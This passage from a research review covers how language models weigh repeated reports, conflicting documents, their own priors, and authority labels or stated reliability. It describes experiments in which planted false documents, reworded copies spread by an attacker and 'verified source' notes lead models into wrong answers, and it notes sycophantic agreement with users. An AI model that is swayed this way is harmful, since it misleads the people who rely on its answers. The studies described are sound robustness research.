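The researchers therefore tried counting the names, dates and numbers in the later article that were missing from the earlier one. A rewrite contains few new ones, while a reporter who covers an event independently usually finds another witness or figure. They treated an article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates and numbers were new. This rule identified between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it identified just 11 of 63 articles that human journalists had based on a shared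 source, because journalists tend to add details of their own. Credits and ownership are still better clues for those articles.

Agents can also share a source. Kawada and Kellis point out that three agents built on the same family of models, or using the same document collection or tool, may provide much less independent evidence than you would expect from three messages. If all three had read the revenue file through the program that dropped half its rows, they would have reported the same wrong total.

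### How models count repeated reports

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether repetition affects language models more than source credibility does. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as someone's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry and a social media user, and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Because everything was invented, the models had no memory of the right answer. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, since many models favour one position.

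The models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This ranking seems sensible, but a model that always followed it would trust a registry's typing error over a person's own account of her birthday.

Repetition could reverse the preference. The researchers set one government table against social media sources in three ways and compared the results with a contest between one table of each kind:

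| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.2 |

All the models came to favour the social media claim in the first two conditions but stuck with the government in the third. Siding with two different users might be reasonable if they were independent, because two strangers are unlikely to make the same mistake about a date of birth. But the same user repeating a claim adds no evidence, and it had almost as much effect. The models were swayed mostly by the repeated text, and they largely ignored the second user when two were named above a single table.

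Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but only the largest Llama model kept its original ranking. They then retrained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, so that its answer probabilities when a table appeared twice matched the original model's when the table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79% (from 45.9 points to 9.6) when a government source conflicted with an unsourced claim, and the model kept 73% of its original preference for the government source. Against social media, the effect fell by 78%, from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the model had learned something more general than a rule about those kinds of source.

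It's unclear how well this would work outside the experiment. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and the retraining was tested on only one model, using tables much tidier than real web pages. The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their setting, though copies are harder to find in real data.

Metales and colleagues tested that simpler remedy. They first showed that models accept more false claims about invented people when a report is repeated. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For the smaller Llama 3.2, the figures were 6% and 71%. A note explaining that the three reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. The note was a reason to count the three reports as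 one, and Gemini accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report without a note. With the note, it accepted none of them and rejected the true claims too.

The researchers then inserted claims into real news articles and showed each model only one article from each group of detected copies. When an attacker had spread false claims through reworded copies, the share that phi4 accepted fell from 67% to 14%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, acceptance of false claims fell from 62% to 9%, but acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made the model more likely to accept those too. Removing copies made almost no difference when two outlets told the same lie without copying each other.

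Newer models can do much better when they know how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly errors from the same source were correlated. With a correlation of 0, the reports were independent, and with a correlation of 1, the second and third were effectively copies of the first. The correct weight for three agreeing reports from one source can be calculated exactly:

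| Correlation | Correct weight, in independent reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost exactly at the two intermediate levels, while Haiku counted three copies as nearly three separate reports. An instruction to use only the earliest report from each source improved Haiku's answers when the other reports were copies, but made them worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol also did worse in that case, because they followed the instruction and ignored good evidence.

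Shao and colleagues gave the models the exact correlation, but no news site or database publishes it with its figures. A model that finds the same dividend on three websites has to estimate the chance of copying. As the investor's case shows, whether that chance is 1% or 10% can matter more than the number of websites.

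## How models weigh a document against their own memory

A model that reads a single document only has to weigh that document against its own memory, without working out which websites copied each other. Researchers have measured how models do this since at least 2021, and their early results contradicted each other.

### From ignoring documents to believing them

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another of the same type. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. Models trained on general search questions gave the original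 answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles up to 75%. Larger models gave the original answer more often.

These models were small by today's standards, and they gave the old answer most often on questions they had seen in training, so they may have memorized those answers. Adding altered passages to the training data almost eliminated this behavior. The researchers also counted "Germany" as an error because they wanted models to answer from the passage, though someone who wanted to know about the war would have preferred that answer.

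Swapping one name for another in a passage leaves clues to the original in the rest of the text. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passage that makes London the capital of the USA but still places the Washington Monument there. They asked ChatGPT to write new passages supporting wrong answers. One named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and described the royal palace there. The models then chose between the answer they remembered, the passage's answer and "uncertain". They mostly kept the remembered answer when the researchers had only swapped names, but they accepted most of the fluent passages ChatGPT wrote. Jeripity Venkata puts that share at about 96%. When Xie's team also included a passage supporting the remembered answer, the models tended to return to that answer.

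Accidental errors often look more like the swapped names. A dividend with a misplaced decimal point usually appears in a table where everything else is right, including a share price that makes the dividend absurd. A model that detected such clues would have some protection against these errors, but little against a story invented from start to finish.

### How far-fetched the error is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models are harder to mislead when the error is larger. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the documents to varying degrees. They multiplied most numbers by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names, they asked a language model for slight, significant and comical changes,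 which might turn Bob Green into Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

When a document contradicted an answer that GPT-4o got right from memory, the model gave the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time. This share, called the override rate, was 31.3% for Claude 3 Opus. Both models are now old, but the pattern is still useful. Models were less likely to adopt a document's value when it was further from their own answer, or when they had given their own answer a higher probability. A ten-point rise in that probability made them between 1 and 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject.

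Both tendencies match what Bayes' rule recommends, at least in direction. GPT-4o showed both when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without a document, it answered 20 milligrams, although the correct figure in the test was 30. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45, but went back to 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

Another example in the paper contains what looks like an accidental error. It gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of about 730 kilometres an hour. Anyone who compared the time with the distance could have spotted it.

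Wu and colleagues also tried to correct the models' choices. A language model gives a probability to each piece of text it produces, so they compared the average probabilities of the answer from memory and the answer given after reading the document, and kept the answer with the higher average. This favoured the document, because models gave very high probabilities to nearly all the answers they took from documents. In a second version, the researchers ranked the two groups of answers separately by average probability, and chose the answer from memory if it ranked higher in its group than the document-based answer did in the other.

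Accuracy in this test gives equal weight to cases where only the model's memory is right and cases where only the document is right. The rates below for GPT-4o follow from the published averages:

| Method | Follows a wrong document when memory is right | Keeps a wrong memory when the document is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 4% | 61.5% |
| Compare probabilities | 39% | 9% | 69.3% |
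| Compare ranks | 21% | 17% | 75.4% |

The improvement depends on how often documents are wrong. Comparing ranks makes the model 39 points less likely to follow a wrong document when its own answer is right, but 13 points more likely to reject a right document when its own answer is wrong. It therefore helps only if the document is wrong in at least a quarter of these disagreements. With a source that is right 99.9% of the time, the document would almost never be wrong. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly from memory. If these rates carried over to 100,000 questions with such a source, comparing ranks would correct about 18 answers and make about 6,800 wrong. It might still be worthwhile if it caught mainly catastrophic errors, but a method that overrules a good source this often needs some way to identify those errors.

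### Why the results disagree

Part of the explanation is that researchers have given models different tasks. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the task. The model had to copy a sentence from a passage in one task, answer from the passage alone in another, and ignore the passage and use its own knowledge in a third. Other tasks required it to report both views. They also varied the plausibility of the passages that contradicted the model's beliefs. For example, one model believed that an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible passage attributed the grooves to Mars's gravity, and the implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

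Contradictions between a passage and a model's memory made little difference when the model only had to copy, but did much more harm when it was supposed to use its own knowledge. On the own-knowledge task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and only 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.2 also drew on its memory when it was supposed to rely on the passage, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its memory implausibly than when the two agreed.

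The drop to 33.7% shows that GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction to ignore the plausible passages, but its answers weren't necessarily false. The passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so many of them may have been as accurate as the model's original answer.

Jeripity Venkata separates three situations that earlier researchers had treated as one. A model may see a contradicting document on its own, it may first commit to an answer and then see the document, or its instructions may tell it which source to use. He tested each of these on the same five models, using questions mostly about films, books and other creative works, and a one-sentence "document" with a false answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence:

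| Model | Sentence shown alone | After the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The instructions had by far the largest effect. How well known a fact was mattered mainly after a model had committed to an answer. In that case, Claude switched to the false answer on 95% of the obscure questions but only 72% of the well-known ones. GPT-5.5 switched less often when its answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation than when a single message reminded it of that answer and then gave the false sentence. With the single message, it switched 98% of the time, even on questions it had answered correctly.

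These figures probably exaggerate how readily the models accept false claims. A bare sentence followed by a question about it looks like a reading exercise, in which repeating the sentence is the correct response. Some of the false answers were also impossible. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and a model that repeats this may not believe it. Every document in the experiment was false, so the experiment couldn't detect whether telling a model to use its own knowledge would make it reject true documents just as readily.

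Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between Longpre's results and Xie's to the quality of the passages, but he didn't vary the quality himself. Fouilhé and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In all 31 models they tested, replacing a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) made the false answer more likely. But something other than persuasion may be involved, because in one older model, Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same insertion lowered the share in many other models.

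A slight change of wording can matter more than the evidence. For Qwen3-14B, asking for a capital in a question-and-answer format or beginning the sentence with "Of course" made a 95-percentage-point difference in how often the model relied on memory. A single prompt is therefore a poor measure of how much a model trusts documents in general.

### Measuring the weight of the prior

Kawada and Kellis tried to measure how much weight models give their priors. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, using eight kinds of problem: arithmetic, word problems, systems of equations, logical constraints, physics, molecular biology, quantum mechanics and genetics.

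They measured each model's opinion before suggesting an answer. In arithmetic, the model attempted each problem 48 times without help, which showed how often it was right and which wrong answer it gave most often. They also recorded the probability it gave to each value they planned to suggest. Then they suggested a value, either in a user's message or as the output of a tool such as a calculator, and measured the probabilities again.

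They fitted the results to a simple formula:

log-odds after the suggestion = w × log-odds before + push

The odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one. The push is how much the suggestion shifts those odds in its own favour, and w is the weight given to the prior. For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, w is 1, and the push depends only on how reliable the source is and how it tends to err. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Every model had a lower w for tool outputs than for users' messages. For Gemma-4-E4B, w was zero with tool outputs, so the model's earlier preference between the two answers had no effect on the final odds. Across word problems, logical constraints and physics, w ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

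### What a discounted prior does to an absurd report

The investor in the earlier example expected a dividend of 51.5 pence and read 5,150. Her prior odds for the reported figure were 1 to 100,000, and the report multiplied them by 10,000, so by Bayes' rule she was 9% confident that the figure was correct.

Now suppose a language model starts with the same odds and gets the same push, but has a prior weight of 0.4. Multiplying log-odds by 0.4 raises the odds to the power 0.4, and 100,000 to the power 0.4 is 100, so the model treats odds of 1 to 100,000 as 1 to 100. After the report, its odds are 100 to 1 in favour of 5,150, and it is 99% confident in a figure that is probably wrong.

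| Prior odds of the reported figure | w = 1 (Bayes' rule) | w = 0.65 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 9% | 85% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 10 million | 0.1% | 22% | 94% | 99.7% |

The discount distorts the model's judgment most when the reported figure is most absurd. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, their log-odds are zero, and multiplying zero by 0.4 changes nothing. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the model only becomes somewhat too confident in a figure that was probably right anyway. At 1 to 10 million, it accepts a figure it would otherwise have correctly rejected. A low prior weight is therefore especially dangerous with a source that is nearly always right, because an absurd figure may be the only sign that something has gone wrong.

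The table also assumes that the push is the right size. The push is 9.2 in natural log-odds in the dividend example, and the push toward the suggested answer was between 7 and 36 in the arithmetic tests. The correct size for those tests is unknown because nobody told the models how reliable the suggestions were, but a push near 36 would overwhelm almost any prior.

A model that gives its own prior a low weight is not always making a mistake. The prior deserves its full weight under Bayes' rule only if its probabilities can be trusted, and these models were often badly overconfident. Kawada and Kellis compared the probability each model gave its most likely wrong answer with the probability it gave the correct one. The wrong answer was more probable on 77–96% of the problems, depending on the model. The typical gap was a factor of between about 18 and 15,000. A model this confident in its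 mistakes should discount its own opinion. Gemini 3 should also have given less weight to its belief that the year was still 2024.

The formula has only one weight for each model and kind of problem. A model that discounts everything equally will discount its sound knowledge that dividends are rarely larger than share prices along with its mistaken calculations. It would do better to discount only the opinions that tend to be wrong, but it would have to know which those are.

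Reading more reports can weaken the prior further. In the formula, each report updates the opinion left by the previous one, so the weight on the prior applies again. With a weight of 0.4, prior odds of 1 to 100,000 count as 1 to 100 after one report and as about 1 to 6 after two. Kawada and Kellis tested this on arithmetic with pairs of messages and found roughly the predicted pattern. The second message also reduced the influence of the first, so later messages counted for more. The models sensibly discounted most of the effect of exact repeats, but models in other experiments did not.

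### Why the same source can help one model and harm another

Whether a source improves a model's answers depends on how good the model is without it. Kawada and Kellis calculate the reliability at which a source neither helps nor harms:

threshold = (accuracy alone − accuracy when shown a wrong answer) / (accuracy when shown a correct answer − accuracy when shown a wrong answer)

A source more reliable than the threshold improves the model's accuracy, provided that correct answers help it more than wrong ones do. Take two imaginary models:

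| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 20% | 95% |
| Accuracy when shown a correct answer | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy when shown a wrong answer | 10% | 40% |
| Threshold | 12.5% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy with a source that is right 80% of the time | 74% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy with a source that is right 99.9% of the time | 89.9% | 97.9% |

The source that is right 80% of the time more than triples the weak model's accuracy but lowers the strong model's. The strong model has little to gain, and it abandons many of its correct answers when the source is wrong.

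The real models behaved in much the same way. On arithmetic problems that a model could almost never solve alone, seeing a near miss (a wrong answer close to the correct one) raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that a model always solved alone, a near miss reduced its accuracy to 40.8%. For eight of the nine models, near misses began to do harm once the model's chance of solving the problem alone passed a point between 16% and 47%, depending on the model. Every model's threshold ranged from below zero on hard problems, where a source helps even if it is always wrong, to at least 95% on easier ones.

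Kawada and Kellis conclude that no rule based on the source alone, such as "always consult the calculator", is best for any of these models. They are right, but the loss from such a rule may be small. With a source that was right 80% of the time, always consulting it lowered accuracy by 0 to 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only when it helped. Never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. The case for consulting a source that is right 99.9% of the time is stronger still. But the formula counts every mistake equally, so it can favor a source whose rare errors are ruinous. The strong model in the table gains three percentage points from the better source, but when that source is wrong, the model answers wrongly 60% of the time instead of 5%.

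The kind of error matters as well as the number. In arithmetic, every model was more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it was the model's own most common mistake. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common mistake 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers it had never given. If two calculators each made 100 errors in 10,000 results, Gemma would repeat about 65 of them if they all matched its most common mistakes, but about six if they were all answers it had never given. The two largest Llama models accepted their most common mistakes 99% of the time, but they also accepted about 65% of the wrong answers they had never given.

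A test that plants arbitrary wrong values may therefore understate the danger. Models are most likely to accept errors that seem right to them, and another language model is a likely source of such errors because it may have learned the same misconceptions. A person's errors of scale, like those in *Nikkei*, should be easier to resist because models rarely make them. In Kawada and Kellis's word problems, models were least likely to accept a value ten times too small and most likely to accept a near miss. This is mildly encouraging for readers worried about catastrophic errors, since models resist the largest errors most.

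### What these tests leave out

Multiple-choice questions may change the behaviour they measure. Xie's list of options always included the answer that the model remembered, which could lead the model to choose an answer it would not otherwise have given. Sun, Bai and Dredze also used four options for most of their tasks. A model that must pick from a list can't reply that the document gives 5,150 pence, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, even though that kind of answer would often be the most useful.

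Arithmetic has a different drawback. The model can calculate the answer, so its "prior" partly reflects how well it calculates. For figures it can't calculate, such as last year's dividend or the number of people who died in an earthquake, it often has only a rough idea of what is possible, and a weight measured on sums may not apply. When a document disagrees with it, a model might heavily discount a shaky calculation but still rely on its rough idea that a dividend can't be 60 times the share price, or it might discount both.

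Kawada and Kellis can measure a model's prior weight only where they can read its answer probabilities, and they measured it only in open-weight models with at most about 70 billion parameters. The prior weights of the strongest commercial models are unknown. Most of the models tested also did little reasoning before answering. On the physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens they had for reasoning. Gemma-4-31B, an exception, adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when its reasoning was short and 21% when it was long. Models that reason at length may therefore resist errors better, although some models adopted answers that they had rejected when asked to check them.

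All of these experiments also contained far more errors than a good source would. In ClashEval, most of the documents were wrong, and in Jeripity Venkata's tests all of them were. None of the researchers gave a model a long run of correct reports from one source followed by a single absurd one. A model that has just read 999 correct dividends might trust the next one more than these results suggest, or it might notice a figure a hundred times too large more easily because it can compare it with the other 999.

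## How models respond to authority labels and stated reliability

Documents often come with a sign of how much to trust them, such as a "verified" badge or the name of a respected journal. Most experiments described so far gave models no such information. A model that used these signs well could rely heavily on a source that is nearly always right and give little weight to one that isn't.

### A note from a "verified source"

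Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered Uranus when asked which planet has a moon called Ophelia. The researchers then added a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave the answer as Saturn, and the model switched to Saturn. The table shows each model's override rate, which is how often it switched on questions it had answered correctly without the note.

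| Model | Correct without the note | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 91% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97% | 0.6% |

The scoring software could interpret only 77% of Gemini's replies, but that share was the same without the note, so the note probably didn't cause the problem. Kumar and Chopra treat Gemini as a real exception.

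OLMo-3.1's result is less alarming than it looks because many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. It got 47% of these questions right, and random guessing would get half. A model that is guessing should defer to a verified source. This doesn't explain Grok's result, since Grok got 91% right by itself.

Because any suggestion might change some answers, whoever makes it, the researchers kept the wrong answer the same and varied the wording of the note for the five models they could run themselves. The hedged note began "One source suggests the answer might be", the confident note began "It is strongly suggested that the answer is", and the third note cited a verified source. All five models switched answers least often after the hedged note and most often after the note citing a verified source. Gemma gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after the hedged note, 21% after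 the confident note and 66% after the note citing a verified source.

The wordings differ in certainty as well as authority, because "might be" is a weaker claim than "is". But Gemma's largest jump was between a confident note and one that cited a verified source, which certainty alone doesn't easily explain.

### Deferring to sources and agreeing with users

Developers increasingly train models to avoid sycophancy, which is agreeing with users just to please them, but this training may not make models more careful with sources. One comparison presented the same wrong answers as coming either from the verified source or from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure". Grok's share of wrong answers rose by 0.8 percentage points with the user and by 79.6 with the source. GPT-5.4's fell by 3.1 points with the user and rose by 34.5 with the source. The wording may account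 for some of the gap, because "pretty sure" is weaker than the source's flat statement. Qwen and the two OLMo models responded to users almost as strongly as to sources.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the difference inside the models. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts in which a verified source gave a wrong answer, and subtracted the average for the same questions without a note. The result is a "source direction", a pattern in the numbers that becomes stronger when a source endorses an answer. They found a "user direction" in the same way, then removed each direction from the activations while the model was working:

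h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and h · v measures how strongly the direction is present in h. The table shows how much each removal changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | When a source gave the wrong answer | When a user gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
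| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to stop models deferring to sources. But the two directions are only partly separate. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user direction did. The directions also have a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means identical), probably because both mostly represent that somebody has endorsed an answer. A further test shifted only the part that differs between sources and users towards "user", leaving the prompt unchanged. This closed 55–61% of the gap between how often the three models followed sources and how often they followed users.

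The method didn't work in every model. In OLMo-2, removing a direction associated with the model's assistant persona reduced deference to sources just as much, and in Gemma none of the directions tested had a reliable effect.

Removing a similar "authority direction" from Qwen cut its rate of wrong answers after a verified-source note from 42.7% to 5.2%, with no detectable loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Those tests contained no sources, however, so a model that ignored all sources would pass them too. Such a model would do badly with a source that is right 99.9% of the time. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that they didn't test whether the altered models still benefited from correct information.

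### When deference is reasonable

The models in these tests may not have done anything wrong. Only the researchers knew that the note was false, and it cited a verified source. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and a source that is right 99% of the time gives the other answer. Before the source's report, the odds that the other answer is right are 1 to 9. The report multiplies those odds by 99, which makes them 11 to 1, so the model should switch.

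If Grok was about 91% sure of every answer, its override rate of 87.5% was slightly too low, because it should have accepted every answer from such a source. But a sensible model is surer of some answers than others. When asked how many ribs humans have, OLMo-3.1 changed its answer from 24 to 22. A model that was 99.9% sure of 24 should have kept it, because the odds in favour of 22 would have risen only from 1:999 to about 1:10.

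A "verified" label supports a claim only if correct claims carry it more often than wrong ones. A label that software adds after checking a claim may be strong evidence, but any website can call itself verified. Models should therefore consider where the label appears. Kumar and Chopra found that Qwen gave the wrong answer 85% of the time when the label was in a note beside the question and 41% when it was in a retrieved document. Trusting the label less in a retrieved document seems sensible. But the figure was only 27% when the label was in a system message, where developers normally put their instructions. A developer's instructions usually deserve more trust than a web page, so these differences don't seem to reflect how trustworthy each placement is.

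*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, sometimes adding a correct or incorrect hint such as "A subject expert chose option X." When the hint was wrong, the models switched 41.1% of their correct answers to the expert's choice, compared with 12.5% when "most people" had chosen it.

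That looks like a serious weakness until the correct hints are included. The models got 49.9% of questions right with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint, 84.9% when the expert was right and 30.0% when the expert was wrong. By the threshold formula of Kawada and Kellis, the expert's answers would improve the models' accuracy if the expert was right more than 36% of the time:

(49.9 − 30.0) / (84.9 − 30.0) = 0.36

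Most real experts would easily pass that threshold on questions in their own subject. Ravikiran and Vohra caution that their results don't show that the models deferred too much.

To show over-trust, an experiment has to establish that a model would have done better by giving the source less weight. It should therefore include correct hints as often as the stated reliability implies, and measure how sure the model was of each answer before seeing the hint. It also needs to ask the same questions without a hint, and to repeat them exactly, because models change some answers even when the prompt stays the same. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026), GPT-4o changed 11 of 50 answers when the researchers relabelled the options, and four when they repeated the identical prompt. Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often their models would have switched to the hinted option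 without the hint, so their smallest figures may be mostly noise.

A navigation game in the same work by Satla and Nagaraj comes closer to demonstrating over-trust. Models reached the goal in 79% of attempts with helpful advice and 4% with misleading advice, but that gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The researchers therefore also tested maps with no advice. Compared with that baseline, misleading advice lowered the success rate of Cohere's Command A by 19 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1-mini by 14, even though the models could see the whole map and every reward on it, which was all the information they needed to ignore the advice.

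Kumar and Chopra used plausible wrong answers, such as Saturn instead of Uranus, so their results can't show whether a "verified" label would persuade a model to accept an implausible one, such as a dividend of 5,150 pence instead of 51.5.

### Whether models use reliability as a number

A stated percentage is easier to interpret than a word such as "verified", because Bayes' rule shows how strongly a model should respond to it. Ravikiran and Vohra presented some of the wrong answers as coming from a source that "is correct" 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table gives the override rates, with the expert hint for comparison.

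| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Many of these questions had ten options. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a hint multiplies the odds of the hinted option against any other by 9r / (1 − r), where r is the source's reliability. This factor is 2.25 at 20% reliability, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%, so a model should switch far more often at 90% than at 20%. Gemma did, and Claude did to a lesser extent. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly responded to the stated reliability.

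GPT-5.4's low rates may be a fault rather than a sign of robustness. It got only 46% of the questions right without a hint, so a source that was right 90% of the time would have been much more accurate. Whether GPT-5.4 gave that source too little weight depends on how confident it was in the answers it got right, which nobody measured. The researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could and asked for a single letter, so the models had little opportunity to reason about what 90% reliability implied.

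Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested smaller models but let them reason first. Their questions had four options, and each prompt described a predictor that was correct with probability r and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. With three wrong options instead of nine, the correct shift in log-odds is:

shift = log(3r / (1 − r))

At 25% accuracy, the predictor does no better than chance, and the shift is log(0.75 / 0.75) = log 1 = 0. The hint contains no information, so a model should ignore it. At 0%, the shift is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The predictor is always wrong, so a model should never choose the option it names.

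The researchers fixed a set of hinted options for each model, some right and some wrong, and ran every question hundreds of times with and without the hint. These are the average shifts:

| Declared accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Minus infinity | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| 75% | +2.2 | +1.7 | +3.3 |
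| 95% | +4.0 | +1.9 | +4.0 |
| 99% | +5.7 | +1.9 | +4.3 |

Both models moved towards the hint even when they were told in the prompt that the predictor was always wrong. Without a hint, they chose the hinted options about 49% of the time. With a hint from that predictor, Gemma chose them 73% of the time and Qwen 79%.

A model should respond to the difference between a stated reliability of 5% and one of 95%, even if it reasonably doubts that any predictor is wrong every time or suspects a mistake in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the shift should rise by 5.9 over that range. Qwen's rose by 1.5 and Gemma's by 0.4. Qwen's shift was almost exactly right at 95%, but apparently by coincidence, since it was far too high for less reliable predictors and too low for a more reliable one.

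Gemma's figures also show that a model can trust bad sources too much and excellent ones too little. A hint from a predictor that is right 99% of the time should multiply the odds by 297, but it multiplied Gemma's by about 7.

The models could use a hint that ruled out an option. When the prompt attributed "the answer is not (X)" to a professor, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But they apparently failed to infer that an option is wrong when a source that is always wrong suggests it. Plainer warnings did not fully work either. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested option by 0.4 in both models. When the hint was in a retrieved document, a sentence telling the models not to rely on it reduced the shift by one to two units but left it clearly positive.

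Much of the effect seems to come from the presence of a suggestion, regardless of its source. A prompt stating that the user's dog thought the answer was X multiplied the odds of X by about 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma, almost the same as when the suggestion came from a friend. Qwen's written reasoning on one question included "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A professor's opinion had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 47 in Qwen and 31 in Gemma.

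Training may be responsible. Guo and colleagues built a tiny language model and taught it to respond correctly to two sources, one informative and one no better than chance, then rewarded it equally for agreeing with either. Afterwards it moved strongly towards hints from the useless source too, although it still gave the informative source more weight. Rewarding agreement can therefore produce this behaviour. The researchers didn't have the training records for Gemma or Qwen, so they couldn't show that it did so in those models.

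All the language models in these tests were very small, with between two and four billion parameters. Ravikiran and Vohra's version of Gemma had 31 billion and distinguished well between stated reliabilities of 20% and 90%, so larger models may be better at using this information. Size can't be the whole explanation, because their Qwen model was just as large and didn't respond to the stated reliability.

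### Why these models kept the full weight of their priors

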